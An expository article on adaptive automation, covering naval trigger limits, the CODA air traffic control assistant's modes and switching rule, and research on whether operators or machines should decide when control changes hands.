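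Plays save the operator effort when she has least to spare, since one name can stand for dozens of settings. But somebody must have foreseen the job. An operator who needs something slightly different may call the closest play and overlook a detail that doesn't fit, or go back to commanding each step. She may also remember the play differently from how the software defines it. A preview of the route and the points that need approval would catch many of these mistakes.

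What the operator delegates also affects what she needs to see. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that delegation saves people effort only if they don't follow everything the machine does, and that the act of delegating should determine what the machine reports. An operator who has told an aircraft to overfly a target while avoiding a valley doesn't need a message at every waypoint, but she does need one if fuel is running short and the only remaining route crosses the valley.

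### Different levels for different steps

TNO, the Dutch research organisation behind the naval working agreements, revisits levels of automation in *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that existing scales assign authority but give little guidance on how people form decisions and revise them as circumstances change. A level's number also doesn't show what the level means or how closely the operator has to follow the work.

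Their alternative starts from an eight-level scale that NASA published in 2003. They name the levels, starting with "human" and "operated" and ending with "mission delegation", at which the operator sets a goal and can do nothing further. They also mark whether the operator is "in the loop" (taking part), "on the loop" (supervising and able to intervene) or "out of the loop". Designers can then choose a level separately for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting.

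Van Tuijn and colleagues tried the scheme on a fleet of uncrewed boats. Two experts in naval operations compared two interfaces as a scenario grew more urgent. In one, the machine proposed tasks and the operator chose among them. In the other, the operator set goals and the machine generated and started the tasks. Neither interface was clearly better in every situation, so the researchers combined them. In the combined version, the machine filters detections and suggests what they mean, with reasons, but the operator can open the unfiltered data. The machine also ranks possible actions, to which the operator can add others. It carries out routine manoeuvres on its own but asks for approval before safety-critical actions.

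Two more experts preferred different levels for different steps. The study had four experts, so it is better suited to finding problems than to showing that the design works, and van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully evaluated their claims for it. They list confusion about who is in control as one likely drawback. The four-stage model of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens already allowed a different level at each stage, so the practical gain is a template with names that engineers and commanders can discuss without memorising a numbered scale.

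One of those names, "human-approved execution", is misleading, however. Under this setting, the machine acts when the operator approves or when a visible countdown runs out, so it is a form of veto, and the action proceeds if the operator does nothing. The crew can lock critical tasks to this setting for the whole mission, and an officer would naturally assume that those tasks could not run without a human's approval. To make the name accurate, designers would have to make the system cancel the action when the countdown ends.

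### Moving the trigger limit

In the methods so far, the operator decides what the machine may do. She could also decide when it steps in, by moving the trigger limit herself.

De Greef and Arciszewski calculated one such limit from a warfare officer's recorded data instead of asking him to choose it. Their software measured how long he took to acknowledge signals from the combat system. Over three scenarios, he averaged 32.9 seconds, with a standard error of 3 seconds. The software added the two, so it would treat any response slower than 35.9 seconds as a sign that he needed help. When the researchers applied this rule to one of the scenarios, 7 of his 21 responses were slower than the normal band and 12 were faster. They concluded that response times could occasionally be a useful trigger but needed other information alongside them.

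The formula also makes the machine step in more readily the longer it collects data on the officer. A standard error is the spread of the data divided by the square root of the number of observations, so it shrinks as observations accumulate. With four times as much data and the same average and spread, the margin would halve to 1.5 seconds and the limit would fall to 34.4 seconds. Eventually the limit would be almost equal to his average, and if his response times were spread evenly around that average, nearly half of his normal responses would count as overload. An officer who could see the limit and move it to 60 seconds could at least stop this.

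People also have good reasons to want different limits. In the later naval trial, de Greef and Arciszewski found that warfare officers left more signals waiting than their assistants did, especially in the harder scenarios. They suggest that the officers concentrated on possible threats, as they had been trained to do, and left the easy tracks for an assistant, although none was present. With a limit suited to the assistants, the system could treat this sensible choice as overload.

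However, operators may be poor judges of their own limits. The officers who felt comfortable while contacts went unidentified would probably have seen no reason to let the machine take over sooner. It would help to show operators what a new setting would have done. For instance, the display could show that a limit of 15 tracks would have prevented all three takeovers in the last hour, and that two of them happened while an unidentified aircraft was approaching.

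Most systems need one limit for taking a task and a separate one for returning it, such as 10 and 7 unidentified tracks, respectively, in the northern sector. If both limits were 10, the automation would repeatedly take and return the task as the count wavered between 9 and 11. An operator could cause this by raising the return limit to get her work back sooner, so the software should keep a minimum gap between the two limits.

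Some limits are distances, such as the range inside which the warship's machine takes over an unidentified track. Reducing this range from 24 nautical miles to 16 delays the takeover by 20 minutes for a ship approaching at 24 knots. For an aircraft approaching at 480 knots, the delay is one minute, but the aircraft is then only two minutes away. The operator can judge the change better if the display converts the distance into time for the tracks she is watching.

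### What adjusting costs

Every extra control takes effort to set up. De Greef and Arciszewski list six main tasks that a crew performs on a track and seven identities that a track can have. A crew that wanted a separate agreement for each combination of task and identity would have to write 42, and with a lower and an upper bound for each, it would have 84 settings to choose before the ship leaves port. Hardly anyone would consider them all carefully. Sensible defaults and named sets of agreements, such as one for coastal patrol, reduce the work. But a crew that chooses a set by name may not know everything it has agreed to, so the display should at least list the permissions that differ from the usual ones.

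People also forget settings. A crew might let the machine relabel civil aircraft freely during an exercise and leave that permission in force when the night watch arrives. The night operator never chose it and has no reason to look for it. An expiry time helps, but it can cause trouble if it returns 28 tracks to a busy operator without warning. A safer system would warn her a few minutes before the permission expires, let her extend it, and show the incoming watch every temporary change still active.

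Rules can also conflict. One might let the machine handle all civil aircraft, while another requires approval for anything within 20 nautical miles. Both apply to an airliner 15 miles away. Designers could make the stricter rule win, but restricting the machine is sometimes dangerous. De Greef and Arciszewski want a safety net that lets the machine act when, for example, the crew has not engaged a hostile missile by a certain distance. If the crew's agreement limits the machine to giving advice about weapons, it conflicts with the safety net. The crew has to settle beforehand which takes priority, because nobody will have time when the missile arrives.

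Stress makes all of these problems worse. An overloaded operator might give the machine far more freedom than she intended, just to stop the alerts. After an alarming mistake, she might take it all back. In the radar example, her two changes raised the number of decisions she had to make from 3 to 18 while a possible attacker was nearby. The software should show this increase before she confirms the changes. It might also suggest a smaller change, such as taking back only the six civil tracks that are behaving oddly.

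A delay or a request for confirmation can prevent hasty changes, but it shouldn't apply equally to every change. An operator who sees the machine about to act on a wrong label needs to stop that action immediately, without working through a menu of permissions. She can decide afterwards whether to change the rule that allowed it.

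## A worked design from air traffic control

An en-route air traffic controller manages the aircraft crossing one block of airspace, called a sector. Her most important task is to keep them a safe distance apart. She also has a steady flow of routine work, such as changing transponder codes (the numbers that identify aircraft on radar) and preparing to hand flights over to the next sector. When traffic builds up, this routine work takes attention away from keeping aircraft apart.

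CODA (COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant) is a European research project that aimed to move some of the routine work to a machine at such moments. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes which tasks the assistant may take, the rule that makes it step in, and the screens the controller sees. The description is detailed enough to follow a change of control from a sensor reading to a message on the display, and to see that a few parts of the design don't fit together.

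### Three modes

In Manual mode, the assistant watches the traffic, informs the controller and takes on a task only when she assigns it. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over particular tasks and waits for her approval. In Proactive-Strong, it starts the takeover itself, notifies her at once and gives her a short time to veto it.

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. Two modes, "manual" and "automatic", would be too few to distinguish recommending a takeover from starting one, but controllers would struggle to remember what the assistant may do in each of six or seven modes.

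Each takeover under Strong covers one task, one flight or a group of similar tasks, not the whole sector. The controller can take an item back at any time before the "commit point", when the assistant starts to carry it out. After that, taking it back undoes nothing, and she has to correct any mistake through normal procedures. Because either side can start a change, Veyrié and colleagues call CODA a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation.

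### What the assistant may never take

No mode allows the assistant to take over separation. The controller alone detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft, handles emergencies, puts aircraft into holding patterns, and changes their heading, height or speed to keep them apart. For anything else, the assistant may take a task only if all of these conditions hold:

- The task does not create, change or replace a clearance that concerns separation or safety.
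- It has no immediate effect on the distances between aircraft.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it and reverse it.
- Nothing in the surrounding traffic or communications makes it unclear who should do what.

The same instruction can qualify for help in one situation and not in another. Slowing an aircraft to smooth the flow of traffic may qualify, but slowing it to keep it away from another aircraft doesn't. A shortcut may qualify if no other flight is in the way. If the software detects or suspects a conflict, the assistant isn't allowed to take over any task for the flights involved.

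The last condition is the hardest to program, because it can depend on what the controller is thinking. She may be delaying a routine instruction to keep her options open for two aircraft that are not yet in conflict, but the software registers it as an ordinary pending task. Veyrié and colleagues expect her to reject, veto or reclaim the task in such cases. In Proactive-Strong, she has to notice the software's takeover in time, when it has classified her as busy.

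When the assistant takes over a task, the task moves to its side of the screen, and the controller gets a notification, a reason and a way to take the task back. This doesn't authorize the assistant to issue separation clearances or talk freely to pilots. If the task involves a transponder code, the assistant might notice that a change is due, remind the controller or prepare the change for her approval.

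### From readings to a change of mode

The modes depend on traffic, task load and the controller's readiness. Traffic covers the number of aircraft and the complexity of their paths. Task load covers the routine jobs that are waiting or due soon. To assess readiness, the project uses data from body sensors and the controller's behaviour to estimate states such as fatigue and stress. The software rates each quantity as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both for the present and for a short time ahead.

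The name "readiness" is misleading, because a higher value means that the controller needs more help. If a display showed "Readiness: high", she would take it to mean the opposite.

For each quantity X, the software combines the current rating X_c and the predicted rating X_p into a score:

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

The weights w_c and w_p add up to 1, and a larger w_p makes the assistant respond more to the forecast. The software then takes the largest of the three scores and compares it with a set of limits. Veyrié and colleagues give the form of the rule but no values, so the numbers from here on are invented, starting with 0.6 for w_c and 0.4 for w_p.

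| Change of mode | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manual to Light | Score of 2.0 or more for 30 seconds |
| Light to Strong | Score of 2.6 or more for 30 seconds, with a reliable readiness reading |
| Strong to Light | Score of 2.2 or less for 60 seconds, or no reliable readiness reading |
| Light to Manual | Score of 1.6 or less for 60 seconds, or no reliable readiness reading |

If traffic is medium now and forecast to be high, its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, which is enough for Light but not for Strong. The table below covers a busy 15 minutes, assuming that the sensors work and the other two scores stay at 1.0.

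| Time | Traffic now | Traffic predicted | Score | What the assistant does |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | Stays in Manual |
| 10:02 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Enters Light 30 seconds later |
| 10:05 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | Enters Strong 30 seconds later |
| 10:09 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | Stays in Strong |
| 10:12 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Returns to Light a minute later |
| 10:15 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | Returns to Manual a minute later |

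The score is 2.4 at both 10:02 and 10:09, but the assistant needs approval after the first reading and not after the second. This effect, which engineers call hysteresis, comes from having separate upper and lower limits, as in the warship's northern sector. The waiting times filter out brief spikes. Veyrié and colleagues make the wait for coming down at least as long as the wait for going up, so that help doesn't disappear at the first lull.

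Hysteresis makes the assistant steadier but harder to interpret. A controller who has learned that "medium now, high soon" means Light mode will be wrong at 10:09, so the display has to show the mode itself and, ideally, the limit the score must cross to change it.

### Lowering a limit

Suppose the controller can also set the limits herself. This adds to the CODA design, in which she can approve, veto and reclaim tasks and select Manual. Veyrié and colleagues treat the limits as configuration that safety reviewers can audit and that should suit each sector's practices and training.

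She lowers the limit for entering Strong from 2.6 to 2.4. At 10:02, the score now meets the limits for both Light and Strong. The assistant enters Strong by 10:03 instead of at 10:05:30, and starts taking tasks without approval about two and a half minutes sooner.

By moving the limit, she has also allowed the machine to take tasks because of a predicted peak that may never come. The current and predicted ratings each have three levels, so a score can have only nine values: 1.0, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0. A score of 2.6 or more requires a current rating of high, but a score of 2.4 requires only a current rating of medium if the predicted rating is high.

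The three quantities each have a current and a predicted rating, which can combine in 3⁶ = 729 ways. With the limit at 2.6, 386 of these combinations (53%) score high enough for Strong. At 2.4, 513 do (70%). Lowering the limit by 0.2 therefore makes a large difference, although these percentages are not shares of her working day, because some combinations are much more common than others.

Changing the limit from 2.6 to 2.5 would have no effect, because no score lies between 2.4 and 2.6. A controller who made that change on a smooth slider could conclude that the control was broken. Designers could avoid this by offering the choice in words, such as "only when traffic is already high" or "also when a peak is forecast".

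Her new limit can also make the mode switch back and forth. If traffic is medium and the forecast alternates between medium and high, the score moves between 2.0 and 2.4. Under the old limits, the assistant could leave Strong at 2.0 but could not return at 2.4. Under the new ones it can do both, as often as the waiting times allow. She could prevent this by also lowering the limit for leaving Strong from 2.2 to 1.8. Few controllers would work that out during a shift, so the software should move the two limits together.

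### Where the rule and the description differ

Body sensors slip, and estimates of mental state can be too uncertain to use. Veyrié and colleagues write that, without a reliable readiness reading, the assistant should rely on traffic and task load alone and go no higher than Light, or stay in Manual if the safety policy requires it. But under their printed rule, in the last row of the conditions table, the assistant drops from Light to Manual when the reading is missing.

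If programmers followed the printed rule literally, a missing readiness reading could make the assistant switch repeatedly between Manual and Light, which the separate limits and waiting times are meant to prevent. With a traffic score of 2.4, for example, the assistant would enter Light after 30 seconds, because that step doesn't require a reading. It would then return to Manual because the reading is missing, and repeat the cycle until the traffic eased or the sensor recovered.

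The description probably reflects what Veyrié and colleagues intended, since in one of their examples the assistant still recommends tasks when it has no reading. Deleting the missing-reading condition from the last row would make the rule match the description. A service that preferred to stay in Manual could instead require a reliable reading to enter Light.

Even under the corrected rule, if a sensor slips during a traffic peak while the assistant is in Strong, the assistant drops to Light and needs the controller's approval for each new task. This protects her authority but gives her more to do when she is busiest. A controller who dislikes Strong can also block it unofficially by taking off the sensor.

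A second mismatch arises because the printed rule uses the largest score, so one high score is enough to raise the mode. Suppose a tired controller has two aircraft and almost nothing to do at three in the morning. If her readiness is rated 3 now and predicted to be 3, her score is 3.0 and the assistant can move to Strong, taking away some of the little work that keeps her alert. Yet Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that readiness should support a higher mode only when traffic or task load is also demanding, and that high traffic is a reason for Strong when task load is high too. By that description, the assistant in the timeline should have stayed in Light, because only the traffic was heavy. The largest score can't show whether two scores are high together, so the rule would need an extra condition.

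These gaps matter because regulators want to know who does what. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "Level 2" for AI systems that cooperate or collaborate with people under human oversight. As Veyrié and colleagues summarise it, EASA expects developers to document how tasks divide between human and machine, preserve human oversight, and give users timely information they can understand. Its Level 2B, which is close to a definition of adaptive automation, covers collaboration in which strategies and task allocation can change in real time while human and machine keep a shared picture of the situation. Veyrié and colleagues present CODA as an early exploration of this kind of collaboration, not as a mature Level 2B system. Before it could become one, its documents would have to show a reviewer which mode follows when a sensor fails.

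### Making 729 situations readable

729 combinations are too many to review one by one or teach to controllers, so Veyrié and colleagues compress them into a decision tree, a series of simple questions that leads to one of three actions: increase the automation, decrease it or leave it alone. One question might be whether predicted traffic is high and, if it is, the next might be whether current task load is at least medium. Each path through the tree can be read as an if-then rule.

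In the example, each route through the tree has at most four questions. If each question has two answers, there are at most 2⁴ = 16 routes, which a safety analyst could read in a few minutes. But each question concerns only one of the six ratings, so every route leaves out at least two. A rule may omit fatigue simply because its route had reached the four-question limit.

The researchers also collected 215 judgements by questionnaire to find out what people considered sensible. Respondents saw a combination of traffic, task load and readiness and chose one of the same three actions. They included expert controllers, students and members of the project itself. Veyrié and colleagues use the answers to adjust limits and to find disagreements between designers and users, not as evidence that controllers would accept the result.

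The tree needs more care when its rules also serve as explanations. Veyrié and colleagues propose taking short reasons from it, such as high predicted traffic, and consider these faithful because they follow the path that produced the decision. But they also say that the limits and waiting times control the assistant during operation, while the tree is a tool for designers and auditors. The tree can disagree with the limits because it receives the six ratings but not the current mode. At a score of 2.4, the limits raise the mode if the assistant is in Manual and leave it unchanged if it is in Light, but the tree must give the same answer in both cases.

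The displayed reason should therefore name the quantity and the limit that changed the mode. The tree would still be useful for training and for finding combinations in which the assistant behaves strangely.

### Five questions on the screen

Veyrié and colleagues decided against explaining the whole algorithm to the controller. Whenever a task changes hands, or is about to, the display answers five practical questions. Here they are with invented answers for one takeover in Proactive-Strong:

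| Question | Answer on the display |
|---|---|
| What changed? | The assistant is taking over a task. |
| Which flight or task? | Flight 417, transponder code change |
| Why now? | Traffic is high and will probably stay high. |
| What happens next? | The task moves to the assistant in 15 seconds. |
| What can I do? | Veto now, or take it back until it starts. |

The first four answers give much the same information as the agent transparency model, from the current state to the projection. The fifth covers the controller's options, which makes the others worth reading because she can judge the automation's reason and act on her judgement in the same place.

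A short notice appears automatically, and a panel gives the controller more detail when she wants it. Each flight has a card in either the controller's column or the assistant's, and the card moves to the other column when responsibility for the flight changes. In Proactive-Light, a proposed task stays between the columns until she decides. A timeline shows what is coming up. A small triangle with corners for traffic, tasks and mental state shows current readings in grey and predicted ones in blue, so she can see which of the three is prompting the assistant to step in.

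All this sits on a separate screen, which Veyrié and colleagues describe as a compromise for research. It gives controllers one more thing to watch, but if the assistant's messages blended into the radar display, controllers could mistake them for certified information or a colleague's entries. The researchers favour putting the essentials (who has the task, what is pending and how to stop it) next to the aircraft concerned, distinctly marking anything from the assistant, and keeping the detailed reasons in a side panel.

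### What controllers objected to

The project developed the design through three workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse. Eight controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience.

In November 2023, four of the experts and three student controllers spent three hours considering which work a machine might support. The researchers started from the controllers' existing tasks and difficulties so that they wouldn't assume automation was the answer. They also asked where help would be unsafe or disruptive. The participants saw value in handing over routine work but wanted firm limits on the machine's role in conflicts. In July 2024, two more experts and two engineering students reviewed a first prototype. They found three modes manageable and asked for an explicit way to cancel a takeover.

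The sharpest criticism came from just two controllers, at the last workshop in October 2024. The prototype gave them five seconds to veto a takeover in Proactive-Strong. They called this "much too short" and said ten seconds would be better and fifteen better still. A controller could easily miss a five-second window during a radio exchange.

But a longer window delays help, and Strong is meant for moments when help is urgent. The controllers also asked to be able to take a task back until the assistant started it, which largely avoids this trade-off. If a task isn't due for three minutes, the controller has three minutes to object, and the assistant can still take it off her list immediately. Veyrié and colleagues adopted both ideas as requirements.

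The controllers also wanted advance notice of mode changes. They plan about five minutes ahead and asked for a timeline covering five or six minutes in each direction, adding that three minutes "becomes uncomfortable". To announce at 10:00 a mode change due at 10:05, the software must estimate the score at 10:05, which includes a forecast for the minutes after it. The preview therefore requires a longer and less certain forecast than the rule does. Some announced changes will not happen, so the display should make clear that they are only expected.

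The controllers wanted very little information about their mental state, just a plain "FATIGUE" alert when it mattered and details on request. They suggested that the system could also alert a supervisor when a controller is overloaded or tired. That might bring human help, which an assistant restricted to routine tasks can't replace. Controllers and their employer would first have to agree on what the supervisor sees.

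They also wanted a symbol beside any value the assistant had changed, training before use, and a demonstration in five to ten minutes of heavy traffic. They didn't want to lose time checking the assistant's work. They recommended using the assistant in moderation, since controllers who hand over all their routine tasks may forget how to do them.

### Does it help?

Veyrié and colleagues did not test whether CODA improves performance. Their workshops produced requirements, and the researchers state that CODA's effects on workload, situation awareness, trust and safety remain to be measured. Eight instructors at one school also cannot represent Europe's controllers, particularly since people who volunteer to design an assistant may be more open to it than most.

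The project ran a separate simulation, which Bonelli (2025) summarises in the conference slides *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*. Four controllers worked with a CODA prototype in Madrid in March 2025, while people playing the pilots answered them by voice. Traffic rose steadily in one scenario, fell steadily in another and peaked twice in a third.

Unlike the design above, this prototype assigned whole flights to the AI, for technical reasons, and marked those flights with a yellow circle. The trial therefore provides little evidence about a system that lets the AI assign a flight's transponder code but never manage its separation from other aircraft. The prototype had two levels of autonomy. At the lower level, controllers approved each proposal. At the higher level, the system assigned flights automatically and controllers could take them back.

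Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts between aircraft at peak traffic. The number of flights passing through the sector did not measurably change. The slides don't give the size of the improvements, and with four participants, one unusual person could account for much of any difference.

Mental workload did not change significantly either. Bonelli attributes this partly to learning a new system and partly to the effort of monitoring the flights the AI was managing, which is the checking that the workshop controllers had said they didn't want. However, CODA (2025), which announced the project's validation results that July, lists workload among the improvements. That claim may rest on two earlier exercises that the announcement also covers, or on a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Bonelli's more cautious account is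 the better source for the Madrid simulation.

The simulator also had limits. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) acknowledges that the simulator's interface differed from those in real control rooms and that scenarios could not run for long. Short sessions are a weak test of fatigue, and of whether controllers stop checking an assistant once they are used to it.

The team could assess mental states in real time from brain activity, and it predicted workload and fatigue reasonably well. Its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little. If the overall readiness forecast also changed too little, it could disable part of the switching rule. With the example's weights and original limits, a forecast stuck at 1 would keep the readiness score at or below 2.2, so even an exhausted controller could not trigger Strong through readiness. A forecast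 stuck at 3 would keep the score at or above 1.8, and the assistant could never return to Manual on its own.

Veyrié and colleagues want future trials to compare CODA with versions that stay in one mode. This would show whether changing modes during a shift is worth the extra complexity, or whether an assistant that always asks first would do as well.

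## Who should decide when control changes hands

In CODA's Proactive-Strong mode, the assistant starts a takeover and the controller can stop it. Starting a change and having the final say over it are separate powers, and most of the disagreement is about the final say. In the traditional view, human-centred automation, the human must keep final authority over the machine. A strict reading of this rules out any takeover the operator hasn't approved, while a looser reading allows takeovers the operator can stop. Critics of both readings think the machine should sometimes act whether or not anyone agrees.

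### The case for the operator

Operators often have information that the machine lacks, such as which unidentified tracks they have already dismissed as fishing boats. An operator with the final say can stop a takeover that looks reasonable on the machine's data but is wrong in the circumstances.

This protects her only if she uses what she knows. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people chose which friendly unit should attack the most dangerous enemy unit. Some participants got a list of possible pairings with facts such as distances. Others got either a ranked list, the machine's top three options, or only its best choice. The participants always made the final decision.

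Recommendations improved accuracy more than plain information did when the machine's advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell sharply among people given recommendations, but not among those given plain information. The fall was larger when the machine was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, probably because people had less reason to check a machine that erred less often. The experiment concerned advice about targets, not changes of control, but an operator who approves takeovers by a usually reliable assistant may also be tempted not to check its advice, and her final say could then become a formality.

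How people feel is a poor guide to how well they are working. This weakens another argument for letting the operator decide, which is that she knows how she feels, while a machine has to infer it from her pulse or her mistakes. Zhou and Liao (2023), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, cite research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about their own performance and workload. The naval officers who felt comfortable while contacts went unidentified fit this pattern. An overloaded operator may also notice the overload late, because monitoring her own state is an extra task that she may neglect.

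People can still respond sensibly to some kinds of strain. In one experiment, 60 people trained for four hours on a simulated industrial process and then ran it for another four, partly in noise and partly in quiet. One group could choose the level of automation freely, one was prompted to choose, and one was forced to choose. In all three groups, this control reduced the harm from noise, partly because participants chose more automation when it was noisy. The same may not hold for fatigue, which builds up slowly and is harder to notice than noise.

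The machine's estimate may be no better than the operator's. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warned in 2007 that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, and that physiological sensors had not yet been proven in rugged field conditions. CODA's more recent predictions of stress and vigilance were also weak. De Greef and Arciszewski mention that a colleague's impression of the operator's workload could trigger the change of control instead. This requires no sensors and doesn't depend on the overloaded operator, but it wouldn't work for a pilot flying alone.

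### What a decision costs

Deciding when control changes hands may take a lot of the operator's attention, which weakens the case for leaving the decision to them. In 1988 Wiener described "clumsy" automation, which adds work when people are already busy. If air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, for example, the pilots have to reprogram the flight management system just when they most need to watch the approach. A message asking the operator for permission to help can also add work at a busy moment.

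Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe a trade-off in which letting the machine decide makes the system less predictable, while letting the operator decide gives her more work. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) warns that others will hold overloaded people responsible for automated actions they couldn't possibly have controlled. To have real control, people need both the time and the ability to monitor the automation and intervene.

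Even when nobody has to approve a takeover, it can add to the operator's work. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people juggling several tasks in a simulation. Their workload stayed higher for a while after a task switched between manual and automatic control. Suppose each switch adds 20 seconds of work for an operator and the automation saves her 10 seconds a minute. Taking the task and returning it then adds 40 seconds, so any takeover shorter than four minutes leaves her worse off. If she knows the rush will end in two minutes, she would be right to refuse the help.

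Finally, an operator who starts a change at least knows it has happened. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people remotely operating a pair of robot arms, suggests that sharing control with an active assistant can cause temporary friction when people don't realise authority has shifted. They may tense opposing muscles, as if struggling with the assistant.

An operator can choose a change without understanding it. She might switch on automatic identification without knowing how the machine treats fishing boats, or press "accept" just to clear a message from the screen. She needs the same information about what the machine will do next, whether she or the machine started the change.

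### When there is no time to ask

All these arguments for letting the operator decide depend on her having time to do so. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) ask whether a car should warn its driver or apply the brakes itself when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly and the driver hasn't reacted.

Their answer starts from four probabilities. Let d be the probability that the car recognises a dangerous situation, and n the probability that it recognises that the driver isn't braking. Let r be the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning, and f the probability that the car mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. When the situation is dangerous and the driver isn't braking, the chance of preventing an accident is

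d × n × r with a warning

d × n with automatic braking

Since r can't be more than 1, automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning, and it does better if drivers sometimes ignore the warning or react too late. When the situation is safe and the driver isn't braking, both systems react needlessly with the same probability, f × n.

The formulas leave out how much harm a needless reaction does. Suppose d is 0.95, n is 0.99, r is 0.7 and f is 0.01. Out of 100,000 situations in which the driver isn't braking, 100 are dangerous and would end in an accident without help. Automatic braking prevents 94 of these accidents and warnings prevent 66. Each system also reacts needlessly 989 times. Automatic braking is therefore better only if an accident is more than about 35 times as bad as the extra harm from braking needlessly instead of sounding a needless alarm. An accident would easily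 be that much worse if needless braking only jolted the driver, but Inagaki and Sheridan acknowledge that it could also get the car hit from behind.

Automatic braking can also be more accurate than a warning, because the car can collect more data before it acts. A warning must come early enough for the driver to react, but the car can brake almost at once, so it can wait longer. If the extra data halved f, there would be about 495 needless brakings, compared with 989 needless warnings. Asking the human first can therefore make the system less accurate as well as slower.

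The usual reply is that the human is responsible and so must have authority. Inagaki and Sheridan answer that it makes little sense to blame a person who had full authority but no time to use it. They also recognise that the law may conflict with their conclusion. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". If that means the human must always be in control, a car would not be allowed to brake on its own, even to save the driver.

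Their case is less persuasive when the machine stops people from doing something. Suppose a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The car could ignore the steering input, which Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. Or it could make the wheel stiffer, so that the driver can still turn it with more force, which they call soft protection. Hard protection prevents more accidents when the danger is real, but in a false alarm it stops the driver from making a safe lane change.

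In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, drivers accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, which blocks a driver's action, even though the simulated car's assessment of the situation was never wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan suspect that people welcome a machine that acts when they have failed to, but resent being stopped from doing something they want to do. Drivers who resent a protective system may turn it off if they can, so acceptance matters even though it doesn't measure safety.

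### Comparing the arrangements

Most experiments compare adaptive automation with fixed automation, so they can show whether changing the automation is useful but not who should start the change. In a 1997 experiment summarised by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, Hilburn and colleagues gave military air traffic controllers a tool that advised on aircraft descents. Pupil size and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the tool came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic.

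*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a more demanding job. Participants supervised an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle, answered radio messages and watched a map for icons that moved. They had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. The researchers set the difficulty using a baseline experiment with 16 people, then compared three conditions. In the first, participants did everything manually. In the second, software identified the targets for everyone. In the third, the adaptive condition, it did so only for participants who had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map.

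Both kinds of automation improved situation awareness and reduced workload compared with manual work. Adaptive automation did better than static automation at reducing workload and helping people notice changes on the map. This is surprising, because the adaptive version withheld help from people who were already coping. Perhaps identifying targets themselves kept them more involved. The result also counts against Charles Billings and David Woods's 1994 fear that adaptive systems would be too unpredictable for their users. But participants couldn't switch the software on themselves, and they might have done just as well if they had decided when to use it.

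Another experiment on simulated process control compared three ways of deciding when to change the level of automation. After three hours of training, 36 people each worked with one of them for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. In one group, participants changed the level themselves (adaptable automation). In the other two, the machine changed it in response to either events in the process or the participant's performance. No method led to clearly better performance, but with only about a dozen people per group, the experiment could have missed all but large differences.

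The groups differed more in their experience than in their performance. Participants who controlled the level of automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose own performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups. The strain more likely came from tying changes to the operator's performance than from machine-initiated changes in general, since the event-triggered group had those too and reported less of it. Operators can see an event in the process but may not know their own score, so this is some evidence for preferring triggers they can observe.

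The experiment with 60 participants gives some reason to doubt the worry about prompts. Forced choice had marginal advantages over free and prompted choice, even though having to make a decision should have burdened people the most. One possible reason is that people who can put off a decision forget to make it. The experiment used a simulated factory, which may leave more time for a decision than a cockpit does.

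Newer results are also mixed. *Affective Shared Autonomy* compared people working without assistance, with ordinary assistance, and with assistance that adapted to their state. On the first task, their average ratings of mental workload were 4.3, 5.9 and 6.2, respectively. On the second, harder task, the averages were closer, at 7.4, 7.9 and 8.0. Compared with the ordinary assistance group, the adaptive group reported fewer negative feelings on the first task and a greater sense of control, but was slightly less satisfied overall. The workload figures are simple averages, so chance could explain the smaller differences. But they fit Rowan's finding that adjusting to changes of control takes effort, and they suggest that people need practice before such assistance helps. A 2025 experiment with U.S. Army aviators compared handoffs that the aviators chose with handoffs that the system forced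 on them.

What the machine takes over may matter as much as who decides. *What to Automate* (2013) compared two aids for operators of an uncrewed ground vehicle, each in a static and an adaptive version. The job mainly strained the operators' vision. Those who received spoken or other audible alerts performed better and worried less, though they felt more time pressure and effort. The other aid helped with driving, which was not their main difficulty, so even perfect timing would not have made up for automating the wrong task.

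### Sharing the decision

The experiments give no reason to let either the operator or the system decide everything, so a hybrid remains an option. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend that military operators set the conditions for automation before a mission. During the mission, the system should at first either ask permission to take over a task or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. For certain responses that protect the crew, it may act without permission.

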